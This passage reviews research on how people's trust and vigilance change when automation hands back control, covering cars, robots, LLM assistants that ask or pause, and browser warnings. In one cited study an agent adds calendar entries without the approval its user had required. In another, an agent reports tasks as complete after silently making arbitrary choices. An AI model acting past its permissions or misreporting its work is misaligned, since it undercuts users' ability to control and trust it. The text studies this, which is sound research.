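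Much of the delay from a handheld device probably comes from moving the hands, which hardly matters to someone at a keyboard. Drivers also need time to understand the scene. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, dense traffic added about a second to takeover times compared with light traffic, while a phone conversation changed them by less than 0.4 seconds.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and concludes that drivers take over better when they have more time than they need, but worse when they have far too much. One reason is that they may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The review suggests that a car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. It also notes that 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers averaged 1.14 seconds, less than half the average that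 Zhang and colleagues found. Those drivers may have been watching the road more closely than people in simulators do.

These experiments are better evidence about how people regain awareness of a situation than about how they lose a skill. Participants can generally drive already and usually spend only an hour or two in the simulator, which is too short to get out of practice. The faster second takeover shows that familiarity with the procedure helps, but Bainbridge was worried about what happens to skills over months and years.

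### Trust before and after a takeover

In the first of two simulator experiments in *The More You Know* (Kraus, Scholz and colleagues, 2019), 31 people played Tetris while a car drove them along a motorway and overtook other vehicles. They repeatedly rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7. Average trust rose from 4.96 at the start to 5.52 just before the first takeover request, fell to 5.28 after they had taken over, and returned to 5.52 after the next stretch of automated driving. The dip counts as a large effect by the usual convention (partial eta squared of 0.16) because it was fairly consistent, but it was only about a quarter of a point.

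The second request came near the end of the session. Trust fell from 5.86 to 5.47, then to 5.27 after the car had resumed driving. Repeated requests may therefore do more lasting damage to trust, although it had little time to recover before this final rating. The final rating also used seven questions, while the two before it used five, which may explain part of the last drop. The starting rating used the same seven questions, and on those, people trusted the car more after two takeovers than before the drive.

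Between the two requests, 16 participants experienced a malfunction in which the car signalled a fault, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. These participants' trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 and returned to 5.74 by the next rating. The event was more a failure than a handover, since the car dealt with the danger itself, whereas the takeover requests came at planned limits of a system that was working properly.

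In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), forty people watched YouTube videos in a simulated car that twice swerved strongly towards the next lane, for about 20 seconds each time. Their trust dropped by about a third after the first swerve. It began to recover within seconds after the second swerve ended and kept rising over the following ratings.

| Event | Drop from the previous trust rating | Afterwards |
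|---|---|---|
| First takeover request (Kraus) | 4% | Recovered by the next rating |
| Second takeover request (Kraus) | 7% | Fell further |
| Malfunction, car stops safely (Kraus) | 11% | Recovered by the next rating |
| Car swerves (Ebinger) | 31% early in the drive, 35% late | Recovered gradually after the early failure |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because the two teams used different questions and simulators. Still, failures reduced trust more than a first hand-back did, and the failure that seemed most dangerous reduced it most. The experiments are much less useful for judging how outcomes affect trust. The events in Kraus's experiment had mild consequences at worst, so we can't tell from them how trust changes when a driver takes over and then crashes.

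Whether the car swerved early or late in the drive made no detectable difference. This is some evidence against the idea, suggested by the alarm research, that early failures are especially harmful. However, everyone had already completed two drives of about 15 minutes, so even the early failure wasn't really a first impression. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by telling participants that each drive used a different version of the system.

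A drop in trust can be useful if it makes people readier for the next takeover. *Do you trust me?*, a study of drivers' responses to automated evasive manoeuvres, cites earlier research linking higher trust to slower takeovers and to not responding at all. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), people who had more trust monitored less attentively. In an earlier drive of Ebinger's experiment, heavy rain, slight swerves and the threat of losing money lowered average trust from 5.72 to 3.77. The share of time drivers spent looking at the video fell from 42 to 27 percent, and they took over more often.

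But this caution may not last. After the strong swerves in the final drive, people went back to their videos about as quickly as they had looked up, before their trust had fully recovered. Similarly, a user may watch an agent closely after it gives up on a task, then stop soon after it resumes, even if they still say they trust it less.

### Explaining a hand-back

In their second experiment, Kraus and colleagues tested whether warning people protects their trust. Some of the 47 participants learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could interfere with the car's sensors and make it stop. They also experienced such a stop in practice. When the car later malfunctioned, trust fell by 0.08 points among the 12 people prepared this way and by 0.47 among 11 unprepared people. The preparation did not noticeably lower trust at the start.

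These groups were very small, and the researchers did not test the explanation and the practice separately. The explanation may have mattered more than the practice, because everyone in their first experiment had experienced an unexplained malfunction during practice, and trust still fell when it happened again.

Explanations given after a takeover seem to have less effect. In 2018 Körber, Prasch and Bengler put 40 people through three takeovers, some with more obvious causes than others, and afterwards explained the reasons to half of them. Those who got explanations felt they understood the system better, but overall they trusted it no more than the others did, and their trust fell after a takeover caused by roadworks. Among people without explanations, trust did not change after any of the takeovers. This conflicts with the dip that Kraus found, although a dip of a quarter of a point would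 be easy to miss in a group of 20.

People can also feel that they understand a situation when they don't. In *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021) compared eight displays with a version that gave no information, in an online study of 225 people. The displays improved people's subjective ratings, but abstract information about the situation did not make them measurably more aware of what was happening. An agent's summary could have the same problem, so designers should test whether users can find the fault after reading it, as well as whether they liked it.

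### Robots that ask for help

When a car hands back control, the person takes over all of the driving. A stuck robot may only need someone to open a door before it can carry on, so its request is closer to escalation. *When a Robot Asks for Help*, a 2022 study of healthcare robots, describes two ways a request could affect people's willingness to use the robot. It could make the robot seem more like a social partner, or it could change how competent people think it is.

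In *Can You Help Me?*, Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that children felt closer to an emotional robot that asked for help than to one that didn't, and concluded that asking builds trust. But a child can feel close to a robot without believing it is good at its job, and an adult who has delegated a tax return will probably care more about competence than closeness.

The effect of asking for help on how competent a robot seems is hard to isolate because robots usually ask when something has gone wrong. In *Help, Anyone?* (2016), researchers made a household robot appear to malfunction, had it ask people for help, and measured how their opinion of its intelligence changed. Any drop could be due to the malfunction, the request or both.

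*VADER* (2024) made a more suitable comparison, between a robot that asked for help and one that did not. Its researchers wanted to know whether asking makes a robot seem less capable, and thought earlier findings were too mixed to predict the answer. Participants rated the robot that asked lower on whether it sought help in good time, probably because it took so long to decide to ask. Users may therefore think less of an agent for delaying, even when they agree that it needed help.

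How a robot asks for help also affects whether people want to give it. *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016) reports in its title that describing the robot's limits encouraged people to assist, while describing its intentions did not. In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024), 24 people encountered a robot that used three styles of request. They found the style called "Work" the clearest but were least willing to help when the robot used it, and most willing when the request was playful. A playful request may help a delivery robot that needs a push from a stranger, but someone who already wants their agent's task done needs less persuasion, so clarity matters more.

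### Chatbots that transfer a customer

When a service chatbot transfers a customer to an employee, the employee takes over the task, but the customer judges the chatbot. The employee has to work out what has happened so far. If the chatbot passes on a good record, the employee does most of that work; otherwise, the customer has to explain the problem again.

A customer who is unhappy after a chatbot transfers them to an employee may be reacting to the transfer, to three useless answers before it, or to the employee's refusal to give a refund. Comparing transferred customers' ratings with everyone else's can't separate these causes, because chatbots tend to transfer the hardest cases. In a fair experiment, researchers would give participants the same problem and the same early answers, then randomly vary whether the chatbot transfers them and whether they get what they wanted. The researchers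 could then measure how competent participants thought the chatbot was and whether they chose to use it again.

The driving results suggest that customers will mind a transfer less if the chatbot tells them at the start that only staff can approve refunds. A transfer after several wrong answers should reduce trust more, mostly because of the wrong answers. Both predictions are extrapolations from driving experiments. Customers who wanted a human all along may welcome even a clumsy transfer.

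### What to expect when an agent escalates

If people respond to agents as they do to cars, a warranted escalation should lower trust slightly or not at all, and good work afterwards should restore it. An error that the user discovers should lower trust more, so escalating instead of guessing would protect trust, provided the user can see what might have gone wrong. Drivers can often see the reason for a handover, such as roadworks ahead, but an agent's user may see only that it stopped. Several escalations in a row may do more lasting harm to trust, though the only evidence for this is a single rating at the end of one small experiment.

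Agents should also benefit from telling users in advance which decisions they will hand back. A user who knows that an agent never accepts legal settlements has no reason to think less of it when it hands one back. Ideally, the user's trust would fall only for the kind of task the agent couldn't handle. The driving studies measured trust in the car as a whole, so they can't show whether people limit their loss of trust in this way.

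Drivers often have only seconds to respond, while an agent's user may have hours, so we can learn little about agents from drivers' takeover times. Bainbridge's operators, who arrived early to study the plant, are a better comparison. Advance notice should still help agents' users, since drivers responded faster to requests they could anticipate. But a user with no deadline can leave the problem unsolved, or tell the agent to try again without investigating it, which a driver approaching roadworks can't safely do.

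The lack of physical danger could affect trust in either direction. Some of the drop in trust after a takeover may be a reaction to suddenly having to control a fast car, and an agent's message is rarely as frightening. But danger also gives drivers a strong reason to accept that the request was necessary. Without it, users may be quicker to see an escalation as needless or as a sign that the agent is incompetent.

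Drivers also get the whole task back, while an agent that escalates may need only one answer. The agent can then continue, and the user soon finds out whether it used the answer well, which gives trust a chance to recover. The driving experiments apply more directly when an agent abandons a job halfway through. Even then, taking over is probably harder than the experiments suggest, because most participants could already drive, while an agent's user may have delegated work they have never done.

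## Experiments with language-model assistants that ask or pause

Earlier research on gauges, simulated cars and interrupted arithmetic gives only indirect evidence of how people will treat an AI agent that stops to involve them. Experiments with assistants built on language models, the technology behind chatbots and most current agents, test some of its implications directly. The most informative experiments record what people do with an assistant's work as well as how they rate the assistant, because a question from the assistant can raise its ratings while making people less careful.

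### Choices that users don't know they have

People often leave a preference unstated because they don't know there is a choice to make. In a study for *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), four blind or low-vision people used a web-browsing agent for a week and made 638 requests. When one participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, the agent picked one of several products tied for the lowest price and didn't mention the others. The agent reported 484 tasks as complete, but in 182 of them it had filled a gap in the request with a default or an arbitrary choice. Later interviews about a sample of the tasks showed that participants had been unaware of the other options in 95 percent of such cases.

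The team then built Morae, an agent that looks for these gaps at every step. It generates questions for itself, such as whether several products fit the request, and answers each with "yes", "no", "unanswerable" or "not important". If no answer is "yes", it carries on. If any answer is "yes", it keeps looking until it has enough detail for the user to make an informed choice, then pauses and shows the options in a short form that works with a screen reader, software that reads the display aloud. The question comes slightly later, but the user has less to find out before answering.

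Ten other blind or low-vision people compared Morae with OpenAI's Operator, a commercial browsing agent of the time, and with the simpler agent from the first study. The tasks involved shopping, calendars and documents.

| Average per participant | Morae | Operator | Simpler agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched their preferences | 4.03 | 2.98 | 1.92 |
| Tasks completed | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
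| Seconds per task | 129 | 87 | 56 |

All ten participants preferred Morae, although tasks took about 50% longer than with Operator. This supports the prediction that people welcome questions that only they can answer. But Morae also played a sound for each action and confirmed when it had finished, while Operator showed its work as streamed images that a screen reader couldn't easily interpret. These differences probably explain some of the preference.

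Participants wanted the agent to stop at once for some steps and get on with routine ones, rather than pause at every step. Peng and colleagues say, for example, that a payment should trigger a pause more readily than scrolling down a page. One participant was comfortable letting the agent proceed alone but thought others would want more pauses, and suggested a setting for this. Another wanted to know how confident the agent was, to help decide when to step in. The researchers propose scoring each step by how much it needs a pause and learning each user's threshold, which is close to Horvitz's method.

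Morae was not very good at deciding when to pause. In a test with 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause, 59.7 percent of its pauses came at the step the researchers had marked as correct. The rest were premature or unnecessary. It also missed about three in ten of the pauses it should have made. These rates describe software from 2025, but its users' reaction is still informative because they liked an agent that probably asked them some needless or badly placed questions. Each session lasted only two hours, so they had little time to tire of the agent.

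### Less checking after a useful question

Clarifying questions can also change how people treat the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a night in New York. Each decision had three parts, and each part had one firm requirement and one open preference. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could do it themselves or pay someone else to.

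Half of the participants sent a request and received an answer of about 200 words. The other half first answered two questions, each about their preference for one part of the decision, and then received an answer that followed their choices. When the assistant hadn't asked, the software chose between the two options at random.

Each participant received three answers. One was correct, and the other two each broke one firm requirement. For example, someone who chose to fit the lock themselves might read that this would be free but that the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the fault by comparing the answer with the list of requirements beside it. They then either marked the paragraphs they wanted changed or accepted the whole answer.

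People who answered the assistant's questions rated it higher than the comparison group did on understanding what mattered to them (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9) and were more satisfied with it (5.3, compared with 4.9). Only 17 percent agreed that answering took extra effort. Their trust in the assistant did not differ reliably from the comparison group's.

However, people who got questions looked at the answers less closely, spending an average of 55 seconds reviewing each one, compared with 81 seconds for people who got no questions. The difference was 23 percent in a statistical model that reduces the influence of a few very slow readers. People who got questions also accepted more answers unchanged, 60 percent compared with 46 percent. They accepted more of both the correct answers (76 percent compared with 61 percent) and the faulty ones (52 percent compared with 39 percent).

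Some of this extra acceptance was reasonable. People who were asked no questions often received an option they didn't want, and they requested a change because of preference in 19 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for people who were asked questions. They may have rejected some faulty answers without noticing the fault. A stricter measure counts only the faulty answers for which people requested a change and named the fault. That share was 38 percent without questions and 30 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

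The location of the fault is better evidence that people checked less. For each person who answered questions, one fault was in a part of the decision that a question had covered and the other was in the part that none had covered.

| Response to a faulty answer | No questions | Questions, fault in a part they covered | Questions, fault in the other part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole answer | 39% | 60% | 43% |
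| Left the faulty paragraph unmarked | 57% | 72% | 59% |
| Named the fault in a request | 38% | 23% | 37% |
| Later said they had noticed it | 50% | 37% | 43% |

People who had answered questions did about as well as the others at naming faults in the part that no question had covered. They did much worse than the others at naming faults in the parts they had discussed, although the questions had not been about the requirement that the assistant's answer broke. For example, the question about who would fit the lock did not mention the one-week deadline. People apparently felt they had dealt with installation once they had answered that question, an effect that Zheng and colleagues call "perceived task resolution".

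The experiment does not show whether the asking or the personalized answer caused this. Whenever the assistant had asked about a topic, its paragraph on that topic also followed the participant's choice, and people may look less critically at a paragraph that gives them what they want. When it had not asked, the option was random and would often have been one they didn't want, which gave them a reason to look more closely. To separate the two causes, researchers could test an assistant that already knows people's preferences from an earlier conversation and asks nothing. If its users also overlooked faults, assistants that remember preferences would have the same problem as those that ask about them.

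Familiarity may explain some of the time saved, since people who had just compared two ways of fitting a lock would need less time to read about one of them. The review time also did not include the time they spent on the questions. But familiarity alone doesn't explain why they accepted more faults in the parts they had discussed.

The decisions were invented, and everyone who finished and passed the attention checks received the same small bonus whether or not they found the faults. People spending their own money might check more. But 143 of the 180 said they always or often compared options and checked details themselves when using AI, and many of them must still have accepted faulty answers. Factual errors may be harder to spot than broken requirements. In a pilot with 21 people, six found the broken requirement and only one found a factual error.

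In this experiment, people checked less after questions they rated about 8 out of 10 for usefulness. Alarm research had suggested that needless requests would have this effect. Habituation is an unlikely cause because nobody answered more than six questions. Removing needless questions would therefore not solve the problem, though it would save people's time.

Users whose assistant asked questions felt less need to double-check its answers as a whole, but they overlooked hardly any more faults in topics it never mentioned than people who got no questions. They might have assumed that the assistant would have raised any other problem, much as Wickens and Colcombe's pilots seemed to relax when their alert erred toward warning them. That would explain the reduced need to double-check, but it fits less well with the second result, because users who assumed this should have overlooked more faults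 in the topics the assistant never mentioned.

Admitting doubt seems to reduce users' reliance on an assistant, the opposite of the effect of asking. According to Zheng and colleagues, Kim, Liao and colleagues found in 2024 that people may rely less on a language model's answers when it expresses uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...". A question also shows that the assistant lacks information, but the doubt may seem resolved once the user has replied. An assistant that has asked who will fit the lock could still add that it hasn't checked the delivery date. Zheng and colleagues suggest showing which requirements the assistant has checked and which parts of its answer depend on assumptions. They also suggest that it check its own work most carefully on the topics it asked about, since users are least likely to find errors there.

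### Approving a plan and its steps

An agent can also show people what it is about to do and let them change it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent that wrote a plan, then carried it out one action at a time in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, others could approve, comment on or replace each action, a third group could do both, and the rest could do neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now far out of date, so its error rates don't represent those of current agents, but the experiment still helps explain how people respond to errors.

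Taking part did not change people's ratings of trust in the agent or improve the calibration of their trust. After the planning stage, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result, and in every group they were right about half the time. Someone who trusted every plan would have scored about the same, since the agent's plans were good for three of the six tasks and flawed for the other three. No more than 10 percent of any group correctly judged a flawed plan to book a television repair. The plans looked plausible, and being able to edit them didn't make people more suspicious.

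Editing made good plans worse. The three good plans started with the top score of 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after participants worked on them. But editing improved a flawed plan for exchanging currency, which put two transactions into a single step, so the agent carried out only one. The plan's average score rose from 2.0 to about 2.4. Nobody who had to use the original plan got the right result, while 10 to 13 percent of those who could edit it did.

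Approving individual actions helped most in a task to plan a trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 3 to 6 percent of people who couldn't intervene got a correct result, compared with 22 to 23 percent of those who could. Most of those who could intervene still got the wrong trip, even though 114 of the 124 changed the agent's actions at least once.

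A pause can do harm even when the user is attentive, because they may spoil good work. It is therefore most useful when the user can see an error or knows something that the agent doesn't. In He and colleagues' trip task, participants could see from the request that the itinerary was wrong. Participants who reviewed a good plan had nothing to add, and asking them to edit it gave them a chance to introduce errors.

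Participants who worked on the plan also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who supervised the actions reported more effort. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, most people preferred to check an agent's work partway through. Participants in that experiment looked at results on a screen, which may be easier than judging a list of future steps.

### How much to do without asking

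Another set of experiments varied how far a system goes before it involves the user. In *The Role of Trust in Proactive Conversational Assistants*, Kraus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) distinguish four levels of proactivity, which means acting on an expected need before the user asks. (Matthias Kraus, who led this research, is not the Kraus of the driving experiments.) The team later applied the levels to a household robot in a study where people watched interactive videos and chose the user's replies. In one scene, rubbish needed collecting.

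| Level | What the robot does | With the rubbish |
|---|---|---|
| None | Waits for a request | Says nothing |
| Notification | Draws attention to the situation | Mentions the rubbish and leaves the user to ask for help |
| Suggestion | Proposes an action and waits for an answer | Offers to collect it |
| Intervention | Acts in the user's place | Collects it |

A system that makes a suggestion asks for approval before acting, while one that intervenes acts without asking. *Including Social Expectations for Trustworthy Proactive Human-Robot Dialogue* (Kraus, Wagner and colleagues, 2022), a video study, compared robots that always used the same level of proactivity with a robot that changed its level to fit what users would expect in each situation. People rated the adaptive robot as more competent and reliable.

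Trust may differ little between the lower levels of proactivity. *Does It Affect You?* (2022) reports an experiment with a tutoring robot in which trust averaged 5.80 when the robot waited for requests, 5.70 when it gave notifications and 5.77 when it made suggestions. Trust developed well at all three levels but not when the robot intervened. However, the evidence is thin because only ten people used the version that made suggestions. The researchers also used people's general tendency to trust as the baseline, so the change over the session partly reflects the difference between two scales.

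These results suggest that offering help does little harm to trust and that acting without permission can do more harm. But they don't show whether people object to intervention itself or only to intervention they didn't want.

### When the agent ignores what the user said about asking

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by giving the imaginary user an explicit wish. Thirty students and professionals, nearly all of whom had used agents, read records of an agent's work over a simulated week. They imagined being the user and rated their trust from 1 to 5 after Days 2, 4 and 7.

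In one record, a user taking a language class tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. On Day 2 the agent proposes a session and waits for approval. On Day 3 the user repeats the instruction, but on Day 4 the agent adds a session and a reminder without asking, then reports what it did. The time is free and the details are correct. In other records, the user told the agent to act without asking, but it keeps asking.

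Although every outcome was correct, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points, almost half the scale's range, when an agent that had respected the user's wish then departed from it. Trust rose by only 1.27 points when an agent returned to doing what the user wanted. In records where the agent departed from the wish once and then returned to it, average trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though people rated the appropriateness of the agent's last decision on whether to ask at 4.71 out of 5. One participant commented that there was "no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier behavior".

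In the driving experiments, trust recovered more fully after a first takeover request, probably because a car that hands back control at a planned limit is doing what its designers intended. Oh and colleagues' agent, by contrast, broke an instruction that its user had given twice. In Lee and See's terms, its performance was perfect but its process was not. People's reactions therefore depend on whether the agent does as they said, as well as on how much a pause helps and how much it bothers them.

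Participants trusted an agent less when it repeatedly asked or repeatedly acted against the user's wish. One participant wrote of an agent with permission to act alone, "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice". But people were much more forgiving of unwanted questions when they had to weigh them against the quality of the work. In one set of comparisons, participants chose between an agent that respected the user's wish but left out a detail and one that ignored the wish but produced complete work.

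| What the user wanted | Incomplete agent that respected the wish | Complete agent that ignored the wish |
|---|---|---|
| To approve each action | Asked first; chosen in 68.3% of comparisons | Acted without asking; chosen in 31.7% |
| To let the agent act alone | Acted without asking; chosen in 15.0% | Asked first; chosen in 85.0% |

Most people therefore accepted an incomplete proposal to avoid an action taken without permission, but very few accepted incomplete work to avoid a needless request. In both rows, they mostly chose the agent that asked. They may have reasoned that a user can add the missing detail to a proposal before approving it, but has to repair an action already taken. When the two agents' work was equally good, participants chose the one that respected the user's wish in 88.3 percent of comparisons. They did so about as often when that wish differed from their own preference,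 so they were judging whether the agent followed instructions more than whether they liked being asked.

This result fits the prediction that people resent needless requests, but suggests that they resent unauthorized actions more. In terms of Horvitz's thresholds, a needless question is usually the less harmful mistake. A single comparison leaves out the effect of many requests over months, so it doesn't show that agents should ask whenever they are in doubt.

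Current agents often make both mistakes. Oh and colleagues also tested nine language models with simulated users and found that none matched the user's preference about whether to act, suggest or hold back in more than about 52 percent of tasks on average. The models did better with users who wanted to review decisions than with those who wanted to delegate them. The main tests ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but raising one model's reasoning effort above the lowest setting did little to improve the match (the model was GPT 5.6 Sol).

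The human ratings probably exaggerate how much trust an ordinary user would lose, though the order of preferences is more believable. Each record was only a few lines long, so the instruction and the agent's departure from it appeared close together. The example survey page also reminded participants of their earlier rating and asked whether the agent had been right to check first or go ahead, which drew attention to the departure. A busy person might not notice an unrequested calendar entry, or might be glad of it. Participants also had nothing to lose themselves, so the records can't show how someone would react if an agent spent their money without permission.

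### Help that can wait

Oh and colleagues also asked whether people want help immediately or prefer the agent to prepare it while they sleep. In one scenario, the user is finishing a job application that needs 8 points of a limited AI allowance. The agent could immediately write up the user's work history for a later application, but this would leave only 4 points for the current one. People accepted correct help that competed with their current task in 26.7 percent of cases, and help prepared overnight in 97.8 percent, even though they would have to correct the overnight work in the morning. The paper's appendix gives the increase as 67.7 percentage points, not the 71.1 that these figures imply.

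Most of that increase is weak evidence about interruptions, because the immediate help also used up something the person needed. A better test offered people a choice in which neither option threatened a deadline or used resources they needed, and the immediate help required only ten minutes of review. In 64.4 percent of cases, people still preferred the overnight version. One person who preferred the immediate help said that an agent working overnight might take a wrong direction with nobody there to correct it. Zhou and colleagues' formula includes this same reason for checking work partway through.

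The result supports bounded deferral of help that isn't urgent. It applies less well to an agent that can't continue without an answer, because waiting then delays work the user has asked for. The participants also only imagined being busy, and in the experiments by Peng and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and He and colleagues, people had nothing else to do when the assistant involved them. These studies therefore can't test the prediction that an agent will seem less considerate if its question interrupts a person's other work, or show whether the person will answer less carefully.

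### Why ratings of trust can miss changes in reliance

Zheng and colleagues measured trust in two ways and got different results. Agreement with three general statements about trusting the assistant did not differ reliably between people who answered questions and people who didn't. Yet 81 percent of those who answered questions agreed that being asked made them trust the final response more. The second measure concerns one response instead of the assistant as a whole, and it relies on people knowing what influenced them, so whether questions appear to increase trust may depend on how trust is measured. Zheng and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues in which clarifying questions could raise trust and confidence but took more mental effort.

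Reliance can change without any change in general trust. Before accepting an answer, people have to decide how much is left to check and whether checking is worth the effort. Those who had answered the assistant's questions felt they had fewer requirements to keep track of (4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.3) and less need to double-check (5.1, compared with 5.7). They could feel that this particular job was nearly finished without trusting the assistant any more than before. A scale that measures general trust in the assistant would not detect such a change.

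People may also lose trust in a system without supervising it more closely. Oh and colleagues' participants reported much less trust in an agent that acted without permission, but the study did not observe whether they would have supervised it more. Drivers in Ebinger's study went back to their videos before their trust in the car had recovered. Someone who is angry with an agent for adding a calendar entry might likewise keep approving its other work without reading it, particularly if checking takes a long time.

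This makes satisfaction a poor guide to whether a pause protects the user. A survey of Zheng and colleagues' participants would have shown that questions increased satisfaction, and it would have revealed no drawbacks. By contrast, earlier research that they cite found that features that make people think before accepting an AI's advice can reduce overreliance, but people rate them less favourably. If a developer keeps whichever version gets better ratings, the product may gradually lose the features that help users catch its mistakes.

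A better test is to plant errors that a careful person could find and count how many of those errors people accept. Zheng and colleagues did this with broken requirements, and researchers in a similar trial with coding agents planted dangerous commands among the approval requests. Such tests also need correct answers, because someone who rejects everything catches every error but gets no benefit from the assistant. People who got no questions accepted correct answers at a rate 22 percentage points higher than faulty ones. Among people who answered questions, the gap was 24 points. The two groups were therefore about equally good at telling correct answers from faulty ones, and those who answered questions accepted more because they were readier to accept any answer.

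## Warnings and alerts in web browsers and hospitals

Web browsers and hospital prescribing systems have used warnings to get people to stop and reconsider for much longer than any experiment with AI assistants has run, and with real passwords and patients at risk. Their logs cover millions of decisions but record only what people clicked.

### Clicking through browser warnings

When a browser suspects that a website is dangerous, it may display a full-page warning, and the user can either leave or click through to the site. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million of these warnings from Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox. Malware warnings are about sites that may install harmful software, and phishing warnings are about ones that try to trick people, for example into revealing a password. SSL warnings appear when the browser can't verify that a supposedly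 secure connection leads to the right site, so someone might be intercepting it.

| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Apart from Chrome's SSL warning, people heeded these warnings far more often than security experts expected. In an earlier laboratory study by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, 80 percent of participants clicked through a similar Firefox SSL warning. More than 40 percent of all participants said being in the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. For the same reasons, experiments in which people approve an agent's actions may overstate how careless people are.

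Habituation can't explain why Chrome users clicked through SSL warnings three times as often as malware warnings, because they saw only slightly more of them. Over about a month, installations that showed any SSL warnings showed 3.7 on average, and those that showed any malware warnings showed 2.8.

The accuracy of the warnings is a better explanation. Nearly all malware and phishing warnings were correct, while many SSL warnings came from harmless mistakes in setting up a website. Akhawe and Felt cite a finding that 20 percent of the thousand most popular SSL sites triggered a false warning. In alarm experiments, too, people complied less with alarms that were often wrong. Click-through on Chrome's malware warning varied from week to week, between 11 and 25 percent, although the warning stayed the same. Akhawe and Felt suggest that the rate rose when a well-known site accidentally loaded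 an advertisement from a dangerous source, because users trusted the site and didn't believe the warning.

The gap between the two browsers' SSL warnings partly reflects how each browser counted. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again at every visit. If someone left one faulty site at the warning and visited another nine times, their click-through rate would be 50 percent in Firefox and 90 percent in Chrome. Chrome also gave users no way past the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, and Akhawe and Felt left those warnings out of their figures. They estimate that these warnings could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. The rate at which users approve an agent's requests would be just as hard to interpret without knowing whether the agent remembers permissions.

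Chrome users showed some signs of habituation. The most common SSL error made up 56 percent of the warnings, and users clicked through it 82 percent of the time, with about half of those clicks coming within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 18 percent, and users clicked through those warnings 57 percent of the time and took about a second longer. But an expired certificate often appears on a site that used to work, so the warning may simply be more surprising. With only three common types of error to compare, we can't separate the effects of surprise and frequency.

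The logs also don't record which SSL warnings were about real attacks, or whether users who left a site then opened it in another browser. Even so, some people who ignored the warnings were clearly thinking about them. In Firefox, 21 percent of the time, users unticked the box that would have made their exception permanent.

### A new design for the same warning

Felt and other researchers at Google then tried to improve Chrome's SSL warning (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015, *Improving SSL Warnings*). They replaced its technical language with a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information. They also made the button for leaving bright blue and hid the link for proceeding behind the word "Advanced".

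In an experiment, users of early versions of Chrome heeded the old warning 31 percent of the time, the new wording in the old layout 32 percent of the time, and the new wording in the new layout 58 percent of the time. When Google released the new warning to everyone, the rate rose from 37 to 62 percent, and it was still 61 percent several months later. Novelty is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, especially since most users saw no more than one SSL warning a month.

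The new design did little to improve people's understanding. Felt and colleagues asked survey respondents what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers. With the new wording, 49 percent correctly chose "A hacker might read your email" over an answer about malware. With Chrome's old wording, only 38 percent did, which is worse than guessing.

The layout therefore made people safer mainly by steering them. This is reasonable when leaving is nearly always the safe choice, but some of the additional people who left were probably avoiding harmless sites, and they still count as successes in the logs. If an agent's approval window made "deny" the prominent button, users would probably refuse more actions, both harmful and useful. This kind of steering suits actions that would do serious harm if wrong and that the user can easily allow later.

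### Seeing the same warning again

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) also measured habituation directly in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by scanning people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further with each repetition. The drop was much smaller when the warning's appearance changed.

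The same group later followed 15 people for five days (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018, *Tuning Out Security Warnings*). Each person saw 40 warnings four times a day while a scanner recorded their brain activity and a camera tracked their eyes. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the others varied, for example by turning red or jiggling. On average, people's eyes rested on 9.1 points of an image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Their attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the five days, more slowly for the varied warnings.

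People may look less at a familiar warning simply because they recognize it, and still respond correctly. To test this, Vance and colleagues ran a three-week field experiment in which 102 students installed and ranked three phone apps each weekday from a store the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as permission to delete their photos or charge their credit card.

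The students became much less careful even though they saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. The share of forbidden apps they rejected fell from 87 to 55 percent among those whose warning always looked the same, and from 87 to 76 percent among those whose warning kept changing. In a statistical model, each warning reduced the odds that a student would reject the next forbidden app by about 2.7 percent if its appearance was fixed and 1.2 percent if it varied. These small effects add up over the roughly 70 warnings that each student saw.

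Habituation may not be the only reason for the decline. None of the apps did any harm, so students may have learned that the warnings didn't matter (a cry-wolf effect). They may also have grown bored with the assignment. These explanations apply to both groups, so they don't easily account for the difference between them. But half of the 16 versions of the changing warning were animated, so part of the benefit may have come from movement rather than variety. No group saw the same animated warning every time, so the study can't separate the two effects.

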